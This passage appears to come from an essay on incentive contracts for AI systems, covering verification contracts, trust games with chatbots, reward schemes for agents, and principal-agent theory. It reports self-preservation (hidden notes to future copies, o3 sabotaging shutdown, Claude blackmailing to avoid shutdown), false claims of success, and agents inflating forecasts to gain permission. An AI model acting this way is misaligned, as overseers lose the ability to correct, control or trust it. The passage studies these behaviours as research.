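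Saig and colleagues calculated the best contract for a public dataset of 805 requests, assuming that the company could run any of three older OpenAI models. The customer could check for free whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, or pay for a human comparison with a reference answer from GPT-4. They assumed that an answer better than the reference was worth $2 to the customer. The best contract pays 3 cents for any long answer. It sends short answers for comparison and pays 47 cents for each one that beats the reference. The customer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that didn't choose checks based on earlier results, which paid by length alone.

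This is a calculation from benchmark data, not a trial with a real provider. It assumes that the company chooses only which model to run. A real company might also tell its models to be brief, because a short answer with more than a 6% chance of beating the reference earns more on average than a long one.

A customer who does the comparison herself also has the same reason as the editor to call good work poor, because she saves 47 cents by saying that a good answer lost. Saig and colleagues assume that the reported result can be trusted. In practice, this requires a reader both sides trust or a customer who values future business with the other side.

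The customer could save more by checking at random, for instance by having the reader check a tenth as many answers and paying ten times as much for those that pass. In theory, she could keep reducing the checks and raising the payment until checks cost almost nothing and the company had a tiny chance of an enormous payment. Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions that each rule this out: either the customer cannot commit in advance to how often she will check, or a check can only reduce the payment. Under either restriction, random checks never cost her more than fixed ones and sometimes cost less.

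They also studied programming problems, where the customer first tries the system on two problems and can then pay for a larger test of eight. If the larger test is cheap, she should run it if the system solves both problems. If it costs more, she should run it only if the system fails both, and if it costs too much, she should never run it.

### Offering the model money

In all of these contracts, the company receives the payment and chooses the model, so the model does not need to want anything. Other experiments make the model itself the agent, usually by describing a game to it.

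In a trust game, a player can send some of her money to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies it, often by three, and the stranger decides how much to return. If she sends £6 of her £10, he receives £18, and both gain if he returns more than £6. A selfish stranger would return nothing, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing. The game resembles gift exchange, in which an employer pays more than she has to and hopes for extra effort in return.

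*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports trust games with three early chatbots, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard. They exchanged amounts well above zero, even when told to play a selfish person. Without an assigned character, Claude sent about half its points in a single game and over 60% at the start of a repeated one, much as people build up trust. But in the repeated game, the chatbots' repayments, which correspond to an employee's effort, differed from people's.

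These results don't show that a chatbot valued the points. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that language models learn from economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave. The prompt for a trust game in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) begins with the phrase "Standard trust-game experiment". A model could send half its money because people usually do so in accounts of trust games.

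The stakes in these games may also exist only in the text. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) raises the stakes by multiplying a number in the prompt by 10, 100 or 1,000. One version of the instructions asks the model to act as a human decision maker, which directly invites it to imitate people.

Threats can affect performance too. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) compared requests in tones ranging from sycophantic to threatening. Gemini 2.5 Flash was most accurate when the request was rude or threatening, while the smaller Flash Lite did worse at both extremes. A third model's accuracy varied by no more than 2% with tone. The paper suggests that a threat may make Flash reason for longer. If so, a user could get the same benefit by asking it to do that.

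*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested a promise of pay more directly. A model attempted 60 tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting or answering questions from documents, and a program checked the results. The model succeeded at 54 tasks with a neutral prompt and 52 when told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). Because the model failed only six tasks with the neutral prompt, there was little room for improvement, and the test could have missed a modest benefit.

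### Imitation or a lasting motive

If a model works just as hard when a promised tip never arrives, the promise is acting as an instruction rather than a payment. An employer might not care whether the model is imitating people or wants the tip, as long as it works harder. But the promise may lose its effect if later models learn from their training text that such promises are usually false.

A model with a lasting motive should respond the same way when the experimenter describes the game in unfamiliar terms. If it has a record of earlier dealings, it should respond less to someone who broke her promises. It should also choose the payment over something else it would normally pursue. Passing these tests wouldn't show that the model feels anything, but it would show that an incentive's effect could depend on more than wording.

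The evidence on lasting aims is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite several studies in which models chose as if they had consistent preferences, and one by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) that challenges the idea that those preferences are stable. They also describe safety tests in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. These actions seem to be better evidence of an aim that lasts beyond one exchange than a generous move in a trust game, although a model could also have learned them from stories about AI.

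### An AI workforce in simulation

Su argues that a real incentive must change what an agent can do or what it receives, and must depend on verified results. Su's proposal applies to AI assistants that keep their memory and accounts for months. An assistant with a good record would earn a larger computing budget and wider permissions, such as sending email without approval, and would lose permissions after a verified incident.

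In the main test, this scheme raised verified success from 54.4% of tasks to 81.1%. The gaming rate, the share of claimed successes that were false, fell from 33.3% to 11.5%. But the agents were simulated. Each was a formula that set effort according to rewards and costs, so Su assumed that agents respond to incentives rather than testing whether they do.

Even in the simulation, effort explains little of the gain. Average effort rose from almost zero to 0.556 on a scale from 0 to 1, which in Su's formula can raise the chance of success by only about 4 percentage points. Over half of that effort could come from another of Su's assumptions, that only agents under the full scheme receive an extra reward for effort itself. Raising or lowering the bonus had no detectable effect on the value the agents produced per unit of cost.

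Most of the gain must have come from giving agents the models and permissions they needed. The success rate on the most complex tasks rose from 13.8% to 88.4% because the comparison agents always used a mid-sized model and lacked some permissions. A firm would see a similar improvement if it let its staff use the right tools, even if their motivation stayed the same.

Su also tried part of the scheme on real models, using the same 60 tasks. The more valuable tasks went to a larger model with more time to think, and the system got a second attempt with feedback after a failure. The success rate rose from 90% to 100% (p = 0.032), and from 60% to 100% on the hardest group, 15 scheduling tasks. The cost was 4.8 times as high. A larger model and a second attempt would help even if the system did not respond to incentives. Real models falsely claimed success in at most 1.7% of cases, far less often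 than the simulated ones, but the tasks were short and a program checked them.

According to the proposal, an assistant should keep its identity because an agent that expects future rewards has a reason to work hard now. However, Su's formula understates how much the agent must value the future. Suppose hard work costs 0.4 and succeeds 80% of the time, while minimal work costs nothing and succeeds 50% of the time. Each success pays 1, and the first failure ends all future pay. Under the formula, the agent will work hard if a reward in the next period is worth at least 0.2 times as much as one today. That figure is correct only if minimal work always ends the relationship and hard work never does. Using the actual success rates raises it to 0.5.

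### When a forecast also earns permission

A developer may also want an AI system to estimate its chance of success before letting it act alone. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study what happens when this estimate is scored for accuracy and also determines whether the system may act alone.

Suppose a company gains £6 if an AI agent's change to its database works, loses £4 if it fails, and gets nothing if it blocks the change. The company should approve any change with at least a 40% chance of working. The agent forecasts that chance, and its score is highest on average when the forecast is honest. Exaggerating lowers its average score by the square of the gap between its forecast and its true belief, and permission to make the change is worth 0.09 points to it. The agent will therefore exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points to get permission, since 0.3²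 is 0.09.

If the company approves every forecast of 40% or more, an agent that believes its chance is only 10% can claim 40% and get permission. The company does better by requiring at least 70%.

| Agent's true belief | Forecast with the bar at 40% | Forecast with the bar at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5%, blocked | 5%, blocked |
| 20% | 40%, approved | 20%, blocked |
| 50% | 50%, approved | 70%, approved |
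| 80% | 80%, approved | 80%, approved |

With the higher bar, the company approves exactly the changes it should. However, every agent whose belief is between 40% and 70% forecasts 70%, so nobody can recover what it believed. The company could instead approve each change with a probability equal to the forecast. Nearly every agent would then exaggerate by 4.5 percentage points, which readers could subtract just as they can subtract a supervisor's constant leniency. But an agent with a 20% chance of success would get permission about a quarter of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that no rule in which the probability of approval rises in a straight line with the forecast can approve exactly the right cases.

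To set the bar, the company has to know how much the agent values permission. If permission were worth 0.16 instead of 0.09, a bar of 70% would let through agents with a 30% chance of success. If it were worth more than 0.36, some agents with a chance of success below 40% would claim to be certain, and no bar would keep them out. Nobody knows how much a trained model values permission. Training could accidentally make a model value it, if systems that got permission went on to earn more reward.

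The score also depends on a verifiable outcome. The company can see whether a database change worked, but if it blocks the change, there may be no outcome to score. An essay or a piece of advice may never produce an outcome that the company can score.

### Incomplete contracts and stronger agents

Economists call contracts incomplete because they can't say what to do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2019 that the rewards developers use to train AI systems have the same problem, and Hadfield and Koh develop the comparison. An employee whose bonus depends on cutting a factory's emissions knows that he mustn't poison the town, even if his contract doesn't mention it, because law, custom and common sense fill the gap. An AI system may lack this background, and training can change its behavior in unexpected ways. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that learned to write insecure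 code and then suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

This comparison concerns what developers can specify, so it holds even if the AI system has no interests. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make a stronger claim about systems in which one model hands out subtasks to others. The supervising model can't see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers, and tests have found models deceiving people when the models' goals conflicted with their instructions. Rauba and colleagues conclude that developers should borrow economists' remedies, such as monitoring and rewards for good outcomes. Monitoring could work whatever the models' goals, but rewards require the supervisor to provide something the models value.

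*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* questions how far the theory applies to AI. The essay responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that principals rarely lose much to agency problems, so the literature is evidence against some accounts of AI catastrophe. It replies that economists usually assume small losses from the start. Their models tend to have enforceable contracts and a principal who knows everything the agent could do. It reports that an extensive search found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

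A principal might reward an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, expecting it to capture carbon. If she doesn't know of a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide but would kill everyone, her contract could reward the system for killing everyone. When asked about this example, the economist Daniel Garrett suggested that economists give little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions.

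The essay still accepts parts of agency theory. It suggests that computing power could replace wages, and that models of agency rents could help estimate how many resources AI systems might gain. It also argues that people would stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement. This last argument holds only if people notice the problem while they can still stop.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raises a different difficulty in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda. It points out that, unlike in most economic models, training can change an AI system's aims in response to what the system does. It's as if the editor could alter the writer's tastes after reading his review. She would have less need for a bonus, because she could make him enjoy careful work. But a writer who knew this and wanted to keep his tastes would have a reason to hide them, since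 a low rating would threaten them as well as his pay.

AISI also asks whether training AI agents to give little or no weight to the future would make them safer, since they would have less reason to seek power. Su's scheme requires agents that value the future, because an agent that ignores it gains nothing from a good record. A developer would have to decide whether the agent's extra effort was worth giving it a stake in its own continuation.

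### Fair treatment without retaliation

In the theory of subjective ratings, workers' threat of retaliation stops a payer from rating good work as poor to save money. Training a model doesn't require this threat, because a reward is only a number and the developer saves no money by giving a low one. Raters can still be careless or biased.

Retaliation by an AI system could also do serious harm. Hadfield and Koh report that in Anthropic's tests, Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Evaluators who feared this would be in the same position as the editor who faced £150 of retaliation and praised everything.

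Reciprocity could instead mean that developers keep their promises and AI systems are open about their objections. For example, a developer could offer compensation, such as a donation to a cause the system chooses, when the system openly objects to a task instead of quietly doing it badly. Suppose the system has aims that the donation would serve. Doing an acceptable task well is worth 1 to it, and secretly doing a bad job on a task it objects to is worth 0.5. The system will hide its objections if objecting is worth less than 0.5 to it, and will object to every task if objecting is worth more than 1. Its objections are therefore informative only when the compensation is worth between 0.5 and 1, and the developer would have to find the right amount by experiment.

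The promise also has to be believable. A developer that pays only when it accepts an objection as sincere can save money by rejecting it. It could remove this temptation by setting aside a fixed sum and giving it to another charity whenever it rejects an objection, much as the editor did with her £10. Su warns that any scheme that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it something to lose if it is shut down, so a donation seems safer than a promise of more running time or wider permissions.

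An AI system could also contest a rating by giving its reasons to a second rater, as a labeller might. But if the developer raised the reward after every successful appeal, training would favour persuasive appeals whether or not they were right. The developer could avoid this by leaving the original reward unchanged and using appeals to correct the instructions for future raters.
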